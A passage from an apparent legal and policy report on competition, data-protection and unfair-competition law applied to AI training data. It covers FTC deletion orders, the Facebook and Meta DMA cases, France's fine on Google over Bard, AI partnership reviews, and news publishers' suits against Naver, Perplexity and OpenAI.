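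The FTC has also become less interested in ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people view deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no payment or deletion.

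In April 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had destroyed 3 million OkCupid photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did this although the FTC had not accused it of any wrongdoing. Publicity and pressure from Congress may have been enough to prompt the deletions, though Clarifai can't have lost much by giving up models based on photos from 2014.

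### Germany's Facebook case

The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, applied the law on abuse of dominance to personal data. Facebook let people use its network only if they agreed that it could also collect data about them from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites and apps, and link it to their accounts. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt (2019) ruled that a dominant network could not impose this condition and needed voluntary consent to combine the data. Wolters Kluwer reported that Facebook had four months to propose solutions and twelve months to stop. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called the remedy "an internal divestiture of Facebook's data", in a statement quoted by PYMNTS.

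This was an exploitation case because the wrong was the terms Facebook imposed on its own users. The Bundeskartellamt judged the terms unfair largely because they breached the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Audiovisual Observatory described the decision as the first competition-law ban to rest mainly on data-protection rules. Facebook (now Meta) argued that only data-protection regulators could enforce the GDPR.

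In August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the decision because it doubted that a breach of data protection harmed competition. The Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in June 2020, relying less on the GDPR than on users' lack of choice about how much data Facebook gathered. The Düsseldorf court then referred the dispute to the CJEU.

In July 2023 the CJEU ruled in case C-252/21 that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when it needs that finding to establish an abuse. The court reasoned that access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so an authority that ignored data-protection rules could not fully assess that competition. The authority must consult the data-protection regulators and may not contradict a decision they have already made about the same conduct. The court added that users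 must be free to refuse particular uses of their data and still use the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

The case ended in October 2024 without a fine. Meta withdrew its appeal, and the Bundeskartellamt closed its enforcement after Meta had introduced or promised several changes. Users can now keep their Facebook and Instagram data separate in an "accounts centre" and refuse to have their activity on other websites linked to their accounts. Meta still combines some data for security, for a limited time. The Bundeskartellamt conceded in *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) that the changes did not remove every competition concern. Reaching this outcome took more than five years, though the order was under appeal for much of that time.

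Under this principle, a dominant company's unlawful use of personal data to train AI could form part of an abuse case. A competition authority would still have to prove dominance and show how the breach exploits users or shuts out rivals. A data-protection regulator can act on the breach alone, so competition law would add most where that regulator was slow or had no clear view.

### The DMA's ban on combining data, and the Cologne ruling

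The DMA made the German theory a standing rule. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its designated platforms with personal data from its other services or from third parties, unless the user has been given a specific choice and consented. The article also forbids "cross-use", or using data from a designated platform in another service that the gatekeeper provides separately. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under this article because Facebook and Instagram users could only choose between paying for a subscription and letting Meta combine their data for advertising.

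That same month Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts and comments of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Training was to start on 27 May, and users could opt out. A consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, but the court refused on 23 May.

Most of the ruling concerned the GDPR. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and that less intrusive means would not work as well. They gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that it had told users how to object.

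The court held that Meta was not "combining" data under Article 5(2) of the DMA. It read the ban as covering the joining of data about one particular user from different services or sources. Meta was putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one body of training text, but it was not matching a person's posts on one network to their posts on the other. The judges acknowledged that no earlier case law addressed the point, and that in an urgent procedure they could not consult the Commission as the DMA envisages.

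The history of the rule supports this reading, since the Bundeskartellamt had objected to the detailed profile that Facebook built of each user. The wording of Article 5(2) helps Meta less, because it does not require the combined data to concern the same person. The DMA's preamble also gives a second reason for the ban, that gatekeepers gain an advantage over rivals by accumulating data. A model trained on posts from two giant networks benefits from that advantage whether or not anyone links the accounts. The ban on cross-use might be a better basis for a challenge because it does not depend on combining data, though Meta could answer that its assistant is part of Facebook and Instagram, not a separate service.

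If a higher court rejected the Cologne court's reading, Meta would need users to opt in before it trained on their posts. Because most people never change a default setting, Meta would probably lose much of the data. It could still train on licensed and other public text.

Later decisions have not settled the matter. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner dropped a separate urgent procedure against Meta a few days after the Cologne ruling. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation, but only because the foundation had waited too long for the case to count as urgent, so the decision neither confirmed nor contradicted the Cologne court's view of the DMA.

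### Could a deletion order reach a frontier model?

Suppose a frontier developer promises its chatbot users that it will not train on their conversations, and then does so. The FTC could treat this as deception, as it did with Everalbum's promises about photos. If the order used the Everalbum wording, it would cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the conversations. Unlike the European database right, this wording has no threshold. Read literally, it would require the developer to delete a model trained on trillions of tokens even if only a few thousand conversations were used, although a court asked to enforce such an order might well find it disproportionate.

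The FTC would find it much harder to act against a developer for copying text from the open web. The developer has usually promised nothing to the people who wrote it, so there may be no deception. The FTC would then have to argue that the copying was unfair, which requires evidence of substantial injury to consumers.

The FTC can prove what went into a model more easily than a private claimant can, because it can demand internal records. Its complaint against Everalbum gave the month in which the company compiled each dataset and the filters it used. This evidence depends on the developer keeping good records. Outsiders have little other evidence, because statistical tests of whether a given text was in the training data work poorly on large language models.

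The cost of compliance depends on when the data entered the model. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $500 million on its main training run and $20 million on fine-tuning, the smaller training stage that follows. If it used the conversations only in fine-tuning, it could return to the version it saved beforehand and repeat that stage for about $20 million. If it used them in the main run, it would have to spend the whole $520 million again. Public estimates put the computing cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly $40 million to $80 million, and the largest runs have become much more expensive since.

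An order could also cover later models, because developers often use one model to write training examples for the next. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, which could include a successor trained on such examples. The Everalbum order referred to models developed "using" the data, which leaves a developer more room to argue that the successor falls outside the order.

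Delay would often protect the developer more than any legal argument. Everalbum began building its datasets in 2017 and received its order in 2021, and Clarifai deleted its OkCupid material twelve years after obtaining it. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so an order issued years later would mostly require deleting models that nobody used any more, unless it also covered their successors.

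Rather than delete a model, a developer would probably offer to make it forget the data, a technique known as machine unlearning. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, which the developer wants to avoid. Other methods adjust the finished model and need less computing. In 2023, two Microsoft researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, fine-tuned a language model until it could hardly discuss the Harry Potter books. This took about one hour on a single chip, compared with 184,000 chip-hours for the original training.

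Later research suggests that such methods often hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues took models that had undergone unlearning and stored their numbers at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. On average, the models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove at full precision, and 83 per cent at lower precision. A regulator who accepted unlearning in place of deletion would need a way to test for this. The FTC's existing wording does not allow the substitution, because it covers any model developed with the data, even after unlearning.

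No regulator has publicly ordered a company to destroy a large language model. The FTC took action in 2024 against Rytr, the maker of a generative AI writing tool, but that order concerned the generation of reviews, not training data, and the FTC has since set it aside. *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, connects the reversal with President Trump's plan to remove barriers to AI.

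Regulators outside the United States have similar powers under data-protection law. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored the creditworthiness of Kakao Pay customers. Alipay had built the model with the data of about 40 million people without their consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, stated that these regulators may order the erasure of an AI model trained on unlawfully processed personal data if lesser measures are not enough. A frontier developer is now more likely to receive a deletion order from a regulator outside the United States than from the FTC.

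## 2023 to 2025: the French fine on Google, and the first market studies

In March 2024 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that Google had trained an AI model on news publishers' articles without telling them. It fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about how it would deal with the press, but did not order it to delete the model. Google had made those promises in 2022, before it launched a chatbot.

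### Google's promises to the French press

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, which contains the exceptions for text and data mining, also lets press publishers authorise or forbid online services' reuse of their articles for two years after publication. Lawyers call this a related or neighbouring right, because it protects publishers alongside authors' copyright. It does not cover links or very short extracts. France adopted the right early, in a law of July 2019, at the prompting of the Sénat. According to the Sénat, French press publishers' turnover fell by 45 per cent between 2000 and 2023.

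Google responded by telling publishers that it would show no extracts or photographs from their articles unless they allowed it for free. Most agreed because they depended on visitors from Google. That November, publishers' associations and the news agency Agence France-Presse complained to the Autorité. The new right let them sell permission to use their content, but they needed competition law to make a dominant search engine negotiate a price.

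In April 2020 the Autorité ordered Google, as an interim measure, to negotiate in good faith with publishers. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order and added that Google could keep improving its services as long as the changes did not harm those publishers, even indirectly. In July 2021 the Autorité found that Google had disobeyed the order, fined it €500 million and threatened a further €300,000 for each day of delay.

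The case ended in June 2022, when the Autorité accepted seven commitments from Google. They bind Google for five years, renewable once, and an outside trustee monitors them, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*. Google promised to negotiate on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, to give publishers the information they needed to judge an offer, and to keep these talks from affecting its other business with them. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google and the French Neighbouring Rights Saga* (2024) points out that the Autorité never formally found an abuse of dominance. Both fines were for ignoring orders or promises, which made them easier to impose, but they do little to clarify what a dominant company owes publishers when it has promised nothing.

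### What the Autorité found about Bard

Most of the 2024 decision concerns payment for news. Google had refused to count headlines shown on their own, and had put a low fixed sum on the indirect benefit it gets when news attracts people to its search engine. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 24-D-03 du 15 mars 2024* (2024) does not give a separate figure for the AI breaches. The whole fine was less than 1 per cent of the legal maximum of €26.86 billion, which was a tenth of the group's worldwide turnover.

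Bard, the chatbot that Google has since renamed Gemini, launched in France in July 2023. Google told the investigators that it trained a model called PaLM 2 on text it had collected, then adjusted the model for conversation. When a user asked a question, Bard sent a query to Google Search for current facts, a step called grounding, and then wrote an answer. A filter was supposed to remove any recognisable press text. Google admitted that some of the training data came from the websites of publishers and news agencies, but did not answer the investigators' question about whether any of these were French.

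The Autorité found two breaches. One was of transparency, because Google had told neither the publishers nor the Autorité how it was using press content. Google had been collecting text for PaLM 2 without disclosing this while it negotiated its commitments with the Autorité.

The other concerned the missing opt-out. Until 28 September 2023, a publisher could keep its articles out of Bard only by giving up its place in Search, Discover and Google News. A newspaper that blocked Google's crawler to stay out of Bard would also lose the search extracts for which it was negotiating payment. The Autorité concluded that Google had tied Bard to the negotiations, which Google had promised to keep separate from its other business.

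In September 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, an instruction that sites can put in their robots.txt file to refuse Bard without leaving Search. But when the investigators asked Bard on 10 October for the day's main news from the broadcaster TF1, whose two websites had opted out, Bard gave a detailed answer and attributed it to those sites. The opt-out also applied only to future use. Google said it could not remove articles from PaLM 2 because the model contained no copy of its training data. The Autorité did not order it to try, but Google agreed to send publishers a written summary of how it used press content for Gemini.

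The Autorité did not decide the most important question, which was whether the publishers' right covers the use of articles in an AI service, either in training or in answers. It also did not decide whether Bard had used "protected content" as the commitments define it. The fine therefore does not mean that training on French news was unlawful, or that Google owed anyone money for it. Google settled and did not contest the findings, so no court reviewed the reasoning. A company such as OpenAI, which had made no commitments to the Autorité, could have trained on the same articles without committing either breach.

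### Why AI Overviews came late to France

Google launched AI Overviews, its summaries above the search results, in the United States in May 2024 and in eight EU countries in late March 2025. *Search engines in times of Artificial Intelligence* (Negreiro, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that they were available in every EU country except France by October 2025. Google introduced AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, together with its conversational AI Mode.

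French users therefore got the feature 26 months after Americans did. French law cannot explain the first ten months of the delay, because the rest of the EU was waiting too. Germany then got the feature 16 months before France, and for at least the last nine of those months France was the only EU country without it. Language was probably not the reason, since Belgium and Luxembourg, where many people speak French, already had the feature.

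Google blamed regulation, but only in general terms. Euronews (2025) reported in April that a senior executive had attributed the slow European launch to regulatory uncertainty. When the feature reached France, Sébastien Missoffe, the head of Google France, cited "regulatory blocks in place that we believe have now been removed", according to Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026). PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026) reports that Google has not published a legal or technical explanation.

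The 2022 commitments were the most likely obstacle to launching AI Overviews in France. *Google under scrutiny by French antitrust watchdog over AI Overviews* (Newman, 2025) reports that Benoît Cœuré, who chairs the Autorité, said in December 2025 that it was checking whether Google was respecting the commitments in connection with AI Overviews. Missoffe confirmed in June 2026 that Google was in talks with the Autorité. Three French trade groups that sharply criticised Google over the launch agree with it that the commitments were an obstacle. Their *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, 2026) says the commitments "very probably" delayed the launch by several months.

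Google also changed its terms shortly before the launch. In early July it wrote to French publishers to say that the AI summaries would count towards their payments, and that publishers could opt out of both features without losing their ordinary place in search, according to Shopifreaks' *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to France* (2026). Google had built the opt-out tool to comply with an order from the British competition authority, so that order may be part of the reason French publishers got an opt-out.

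There are other explanations. No authority had forbidden the launch, so waiting was Google's choice, and a company that wants lighter rules can gain by letting the public see the drawbacks of the present ones. Civil-society groups sceptical of such complaints told Kroet (2025) that European consumers were not missing out and that companies needed to be held accountable. Google may also have wanted to wait until the British opt-out was ready, to avoid a third French fine.

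Bard had been available in France since 2023, so the commitments did not keep all AI products out of the country. AI Overviews posed a bigger problem for Google because they appear in Search, next to the extracts Google pays for. A summary that replaced those extracts could reduce the payments, and the Autorité would probably have treated that as a way around the commitments.

The French rules probably delayed one product in one country by nine to sixteen months. There is no sign that they slowed the training of Gemini, which Google continued to improve and sell everywhere else. Publishers' gains are disputed. The trade groups say Google launched without significantly better guarantees, and in August 2026 the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, the main association of general news publishers, asked the Autorité to enforce the 2022 commitments, as PPC Land's *Google faces French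 complaint as AI summaries cut traffic* (2026) reports. French publishers also complained to the European Commission in October.

The Autorité has also used this method against Meta. In July 2026 it ordered the company to negotiate in good faith with publishers, who had complained that Meta insisted on its own way of calculating payments while withholding the information needed to check it (Autorité de la concurrence, *Droits voisins*, 2026).

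### Chips, cloud and data as bottlenecks

While the Autorité was dealing with Bard, it and other competition authorities were studying the AI industry as a whole. These studies are not binding, but they show where an authority expects problems, and the evidence it gathers for one can later help it open a case.

In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French Autorité treated chips as the clearest bottleneck. Developers depend on Nvidia's graphics processors and on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them, so moving to a rival's chips means rewriting and retesting code. The Autorité also worried about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, because Nvidia may favour customers it partly owns when chips are scarce. The JFTC, which published its main report in June 2025, put Nvidia's share of these processors at about 80 per cent.

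Most developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, and a year earlier the Autorité had examined that market too. It found that Amazon took 46 per cent and Microsoft 17 per cent of French revenue from cloud infrastructure and platforms in 2021. It was concerned that customers get locked in. A provider may give a start-up large free credits and then charge it for moving its data elsewhere. An AI developer that has adapted its training software to one provider's systems will find it even harder to leave.

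The authorities were less certain about data. The French opinion accepted that developers can find a lot of text on the open web, but warned that publishers were starting to restrict access and that only rich companies can afford many exclusive licences. Google also has YouTube, which no rival can copy. The KFTC raised a similar concern in its December 2024 report on generative AI, that companies with large consumer services can train on what their users produce and then build the resulting model into those services.

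None of these studies found that a company had broken the law. The JFTC described active entry by model developers, including Japanese ones, and chose to keep monitoring. The Autorité de la concurrence recommended that the Commission consider bringing cloud services that offer AI models under the DMA. By July 2026 it was more worried about the chatbots themselves. Its opinion on AI agents, *Le fonctionnement concurrentiel du secteur des agents d'intelligence artificielle* (2026), drew on a consultation with about forty respondents and an experiment in which the Autorité put several hundred questions to the agents. The opinion concluded that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world market, and it warned about default placement and access to data, as PPC Land reports.

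### Is data really a barrier to entry?

Many economists doubt that data protects incumbents from competition. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker argued in 2015 that it seldom does, because many companies can use the same data at once and an entrant can often buy or collect something similar. They pointed to internet companies that started with almost no data and overtook rivals that had plenty.

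The history of AI strongly supports this argument. OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google, which had both, spent the following year catching up. Anthropic, founded in 2021, now sells some of the most capable models in the world. Much of the text these companies started with was available to anyone, for example through Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of billions of web pages.

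A small developer usually runs short of chips before text, partly because the computation needed grows faster than the amount of text used. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that a developer gets the best language model from a fixed computing budget by using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model). The computation needed is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A developer that uses ten times as much text should therefore make the model ten times as large, which takes a hundred times as much computation.

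For example, a model with 50 billion parameters would need 1 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A model with 500 billion parameters would need 10 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An entrant with a hundredth of the leader's computing budget would need only a tenth of its text, and might well find that much for free. The rule covers only the first stage of training. In later stages, developers increasingly use data that they pay experts to write or that models generate, so money and computing power matter even more.

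The argument is weaker for search. An assistant that answers questions about today's news needs a current index of the web. It also benefits from records of which results people clicked on for billions of earlier queries, and nobody can download those records. In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly because its exclusive agreements with phone makers and browsers denied rivals the queries they needed to improve.

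Open data may also become scarcer. A company that copied the web in 2020 has text that many websites now withhold, and a newcomer may have to pay for that text or do without it. If courts and regulators strengthen publishers' rights, data will become a more serious barrier to entry than it was when these studies began.

### Partnerships that no authority blocked

Because chips and cloud services are expensive, the leading AI start-ups raised money from the companies that sell them. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on three of these partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion. The cloud companies received a share of revenue or equity and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclude other providers. The start-ups had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's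 cloud.

The staff warned that this could make it costly for a start-up to change provider, reduce rivals' access to chips and engineers, and give the investor confidential information about a company it competes with. All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, objected that its predictions of competitive harm were speculation.

Authorities in Europe tried to apply merger control to the partnerships. These are the main reviews:

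| Deal | Authority and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Bundeskartellamt, 2023 | No jurisdiction: OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft invested |
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), May 2024 | No merger: Microsoft's stake was too small to give it influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | No merger: Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
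| Microsoft and Inflection AI | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, which the CMA cleared because Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | No jurisdiction: Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | No merger: Google had no material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | No merger: Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

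Linklaters counted such results as unconditional clearances, but in six of the seven cases the authority never assessed whether the deal harmed competition. Merger law applies only when one company acquires enough power over another, and usually only if the target is large enough in the country concerned. A cloud contract combined with a minority investment can make a start-up very dependent without meeting either condition.

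The CMA's fifteen-month review of Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the distinction in British law between material influence over a company and actual control of its policy. A move from the first to the second counts as a new merger. The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, which was too long ago to review. It therefore examined whether Microsoft had since gained control, in particular in November 2023, when it helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive days after the board had dismissed him, and decided that it had not. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft during the review, because in January 2025 Microsoft stopped being its exclusive supplier of new computing capacity. The CMA stressed that it had not examined whether the partnership was good for competition.

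Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid for a licence to its technology, but did not buy the company. The CMA still treated the deal as a merger. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to review it too. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission could not review deals at the request of countries that had no power to review those deals themselves. The seven countries withdrew their requests after this ruling.

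In November 2024 the US Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies as part of the remedy in the search case. Anthropic, one of the few companies able to challenge Google, objected that losing Google's investment would weaken it against its competitors. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of new investments.

### Musk v. OpenAI

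Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival developer, xAI, brought antitrust claims that the authorities had not. He had sued OpenAI in August 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant, xAI as a claimant, and several antitrust claims. He alleged that OpenAI had made investors promise not to fund its rivals, and that it had broken federal law by sharing board members with Microsoft, a competitor. He also asked the court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case was pending.

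The FTC and the Justice Department filed a joint statement in January 2025 that supported parts of his legal theory. They argued, for example, that a company cannot end a claim about shared directors simply by having the director resign. They took no position on the facts.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. She found too little evidence that investors had agreed to boycott OpenAI's rivals. This was difficult to prove, since xAI had raised $6 billion three months earlier. The two shared directors had already left OpenAI's board, and she saw no sign that the problem would recur. She offered an early trial on the claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose and left the antitrust claims for a later phase.

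OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. No antitrust order blocked it, but OpenAI had to accept conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Under those conditions, a safety committee of the non-profit parent keeps the power to stop the release of a model.

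## 2023 to 2026: unfair-competition and database claims over training data

Musk sued OpenAI as a rival, but most other private claimants are suppliers: broadcasters, newspapers, photo agencies and websites whose material the AI companies copied. They usually plead copyright first and add a claim under unfair-competition or database law, because copyright does not protect facts and fair use or a data-mining exception may excuse the copying. No claimant is known to have won such an additional claim over model training. A court in Seoul plans to rule on one in February 2027.

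### South Korea: three broadcasters against Naver

Naver runs South Korea's leading search portal and develops the language models HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X. Koreans use portals for news more than television, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Korea*, so the three big terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, can hardly refuse to supply Naver with articles.

In December 2023 the broadcasters' trade association told Naver, Kakao, Google and Microsoft that anyone who wanted to train AI on broadcasters' news, audio or video had to negotiate payment separately. It later asked Naver where its training data came from. Naver declined to answer because it regarded the data as a corporate asset and technical know-how. Asia Business Daily's *The Inevitable Has Happened* reports that the broadcasters sued on 13 January 2025, asking for damages and a ban on training with their articles.

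At the first hearing, in September 2025, the judges pointed out that Korean copyright law does not protect plain reports of current events. The broadcasters' claim under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act could cover those reports. *South Korean broadcasters challenge Naver in court over AI training* (Lee, 2025) summarises this claim as an objection to Naver making money from AI services trained on the broadcasters' content. That resembles the wording of the Act's catch-all clause, which protects the results of a substantial investment whether or not they are original enough for copyright.

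Under the test that Korea's Supreme Court set out in 2020, the broadcasters have some good arguments. News costs a lot to make and attracts customers. Naver also competes with them for readers more directly than a pure AI developer would, because many people read the news on its portal, and an answer from its model could replace a visit to an article. Their weak point is that anyone can read most of the articles for free, which may lead the judges to treat the information in them as public.

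Naver answered that it could not defend itself until the broadcasters said which articles it had copied. The broadcasters said they could not be more specific in such a new kind of lawsuit, and the judges told them to try anyway, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Hearing in AI Lawsuit Between Three Major Broadcasters and Naver*. This is difficult for claimants because only Naver has a complete list of the articles, which it had already refused to disclose.

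Naver's other defence was that the broadcasters had supplied the news under content agreements and that its terms of service allowed it to use the articles. The outcome depends on what the broadcasters agreed to and when, because Naver has since revised its terms. Asia Business Daily reported that when a reporter asked whether any media company had agreed to AI training under the new terms, a Naver official gave no clear answer and said that the company does not disclose training data in principle.

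A ruling in another Korean case may weaken this defence. The publisher Woongjin had the right to publish certain works as e-books, and it supplied them to a government project to build a collection of texts for AI. The authors sued and won, and won again on appeal in the Seoul Central District Court. Bizhankook reports that the judges did not accept that a right to distribute e-books includes a right to turn them into training data. If the same reasoning applied to Naver, permission to display an article on a news portal would not extend to training.

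The contracts could also help the broadcasters. The Act's 2022 data clause does little to protect an open website, but a news feed supplied to Naver under contract might count as data provided to a particular recipient, which the clause would bar Naver from misusing in breach of that contract.

The hearings closed on 1 December 2026. *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고* (이상진, 2026) reports that the last one covered the scope of Naver's terms, the copyright status of news, the unfair-competition claim and the amount of damages. The broadcasters first asked for 200 million won each. They now put their loss at between 41 and 47.7 billion won, roughly seventy to eighty times the original total, based on the cost of producing news and a 2025 study of how to price news for AI. The decision, due on 4 February 2027, will be the first Korean ruling on whether an AI company may train on a news organisation's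 work.

While defending this suit, Naver won a separate one over the copying of its own data. Darwin Property, which operates a property platform, had used a crawler to copy listings from Naver's property site. Naver Financial, which had taken over the site, won on database rights. 특허법원's *2024나11433 손해배상(지)* (2025), the Patent Court's judgment of 24 December 2025, forbids Darwin to copy or transmit the listed information and orders it to delete what it has stored. The judges rejected part of the request because it also covered copying in other, unnamed places. According to Asia Business Daily's *Gwangjang Wins "Naver Crawling Dispute*, Naver's lawyers had analysed listings for months to prove repeated bulk copying, and one of them said that the ruling curbed free riding "in the age of artificial intelligence".

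Darwin had republished Naver's listings to people looking for property, as Saramin did with JobKorea's job advertisements, so Naver could show the judges the same listings on its own site and Darwin's. The broadcasters cannot make such a comparison with a language model.

In February 2026 the broadcasters also sued OpenAI in Seoul over ChatGPT's training. Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first attempt by a Korean broadcaster to hold a global AI company liable. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top broadcasters sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that they want an injunction and damages for intellectual property infringement. OpenAI relies on fair use.

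### Japan: wrong answers under a newspaper's name

The Japanese suits are against Perplexity, an American company worth $18 billion according to Fortune (2025). When a user asks a question, Perplexity searches the web, uses a model to write an answer from the pages it finds, and lists the sources. The newspaper Yomiuri sued it in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. Nikkei and Asahi followed with a joint suit on 26 August.

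All three newspapers attack the answers, for a good legal reason. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows anyone to use works for "information analysis", which includes machine learning, and does not require lawful access. 太田 and 佐々木 (2025) say in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* that the exception probably covers even articles that a developer reached by getting around a paywall. The EU exceptions do not go that far. A Japanese newspaper that sued over training alone would therefore have a much weaker case than one that objected to what users see.

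Yomiuri claims that Perplexity infringed its copyright by copying its articles and sending similar text to users. It seeks 16,500 yen for each of 119,467 articles, a price based on its usual licence fees, for a total of 1.97 billion yen. The full claim is 2.17 billion yen. The additional amount is exactly a tenth of the first total and is probably for lawyers' fees, since Japanese courts often add about that much to damages. Yomiuri also wants an order requiring Perplexity to stop the copying and delete the copies.

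Besides copyright infringement, Yomiuri pleaded an ordinary tort claim, not a claim under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. It seeks lost advertising income on the ground that people who are satisfied with Perplexity's answer do not visit Yomiuri's site. If the copyright claim fails, the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling will be a serious obstacle to the tort claim, because Yomiuri will have to show that Perplexity harmed an interest other than those that copyright protects.

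Nikkei and Asahi are each suing Perplexity for 2.2 billion yen. According to MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025), they say that Perplexity has stored and displayed their articles since at least June 2024 and ignored the robots.txt files they used to refuse permission. Some of the articles were available only to Nikkei's paying subscribers.

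Nikkei and Asahi also claim under Article 2(1)(xxi) of the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which forbids a business to spread false statements that damage a competitor's commercial reputation. This claim does not rely on the Act's rules on data. Perplexity's answers sometimes named one of the newspapers as the source and displayed an article's headline, but gave information that differed from the article or was wrong. If an answer misstated a company's profits and cited a Nikkei report, for example, readers would probably blame Nikkei.

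Because this claim does not concern copying, Perplexity cannot rely on the exception for information analysis. The newspapers have to prove that the statements were false, that the errors harmed their reputation, and that Perplexity competes with them. The last point is arguable, though Perplexity and newspaper websites both serve people looking for news. In 1918 Holmes thought that crediting the Associated Press would have cured the wrong done to it. Here the credit is part of the alleged wrong, because the newspapers did not write what appears under their names.

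Even a complete win on this claim would not restrict training. Perplexity could comply by making its answers more accurate, or by citing fewer newspapers, which would be less helpful to readers.

Nikkei may have a stronger claim, which it has not publicly raised. 太田 and 佐々木 suggest that articles behind a paywall could count as shared data with limited access, depending on how the newspaper stores and controls them. That would give Nikkei a claim over the taking itself, if it could show that Perplexity obtained the articles wrongfully.

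Neither suit had produced a judgment by May 2026, and Perplexity was still disputing both. The OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026) covers Yomiuri's suit, and its *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026) covers the joint suit. The law firm Hogan Lovells also lists the joint suit as ongoing in its case tracker entry, *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

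### United States: copyright law displaces the misappropriation claims

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight regional newspapers led by New York's *Daily News* sued them in April 2024. Both complaints included a claim of unfair competition by misappropriation under New York law. The *Times* said the companies' models competed directly with its journalism and took income from the newspaper. Its clearest example was Wirecutter, its product-review site, which earns a commission when readers follow its links to shops. If a chatbot passed on Wirecutter's recommendations without the links, the *Times* would earn nothing.

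Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed these claims on 4 April 2025, holding that the Copyright Act preempted them. The newspapers wanted to stop the companies from copying articles and giving the contents to users, and copyright law already governs both acts. The newspapers needed a hot-news claim to escape preemption, and Stein held that they had not made one out.

The *Barclays* ruling of 2011 had made that outcome likely. Most of the articles in a training set are old, and the *Times* creates Wirecutter's recommendations itself, just as the banks in *Barclays* created theirs. The *Times* had a better argument about chatbots that look up today's news, but few courts would believe that free-riding endangered the existence or quality of a newspaper with more than 10 million subscribers.

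Authors have had the same difficulty in California. In July 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the unfair-competition claim by the novelist Paul Tremblay and others against OpenAI for training on their books. She also relied on preemption, although California's statute is much broader than New York's misappropriation doctrine.

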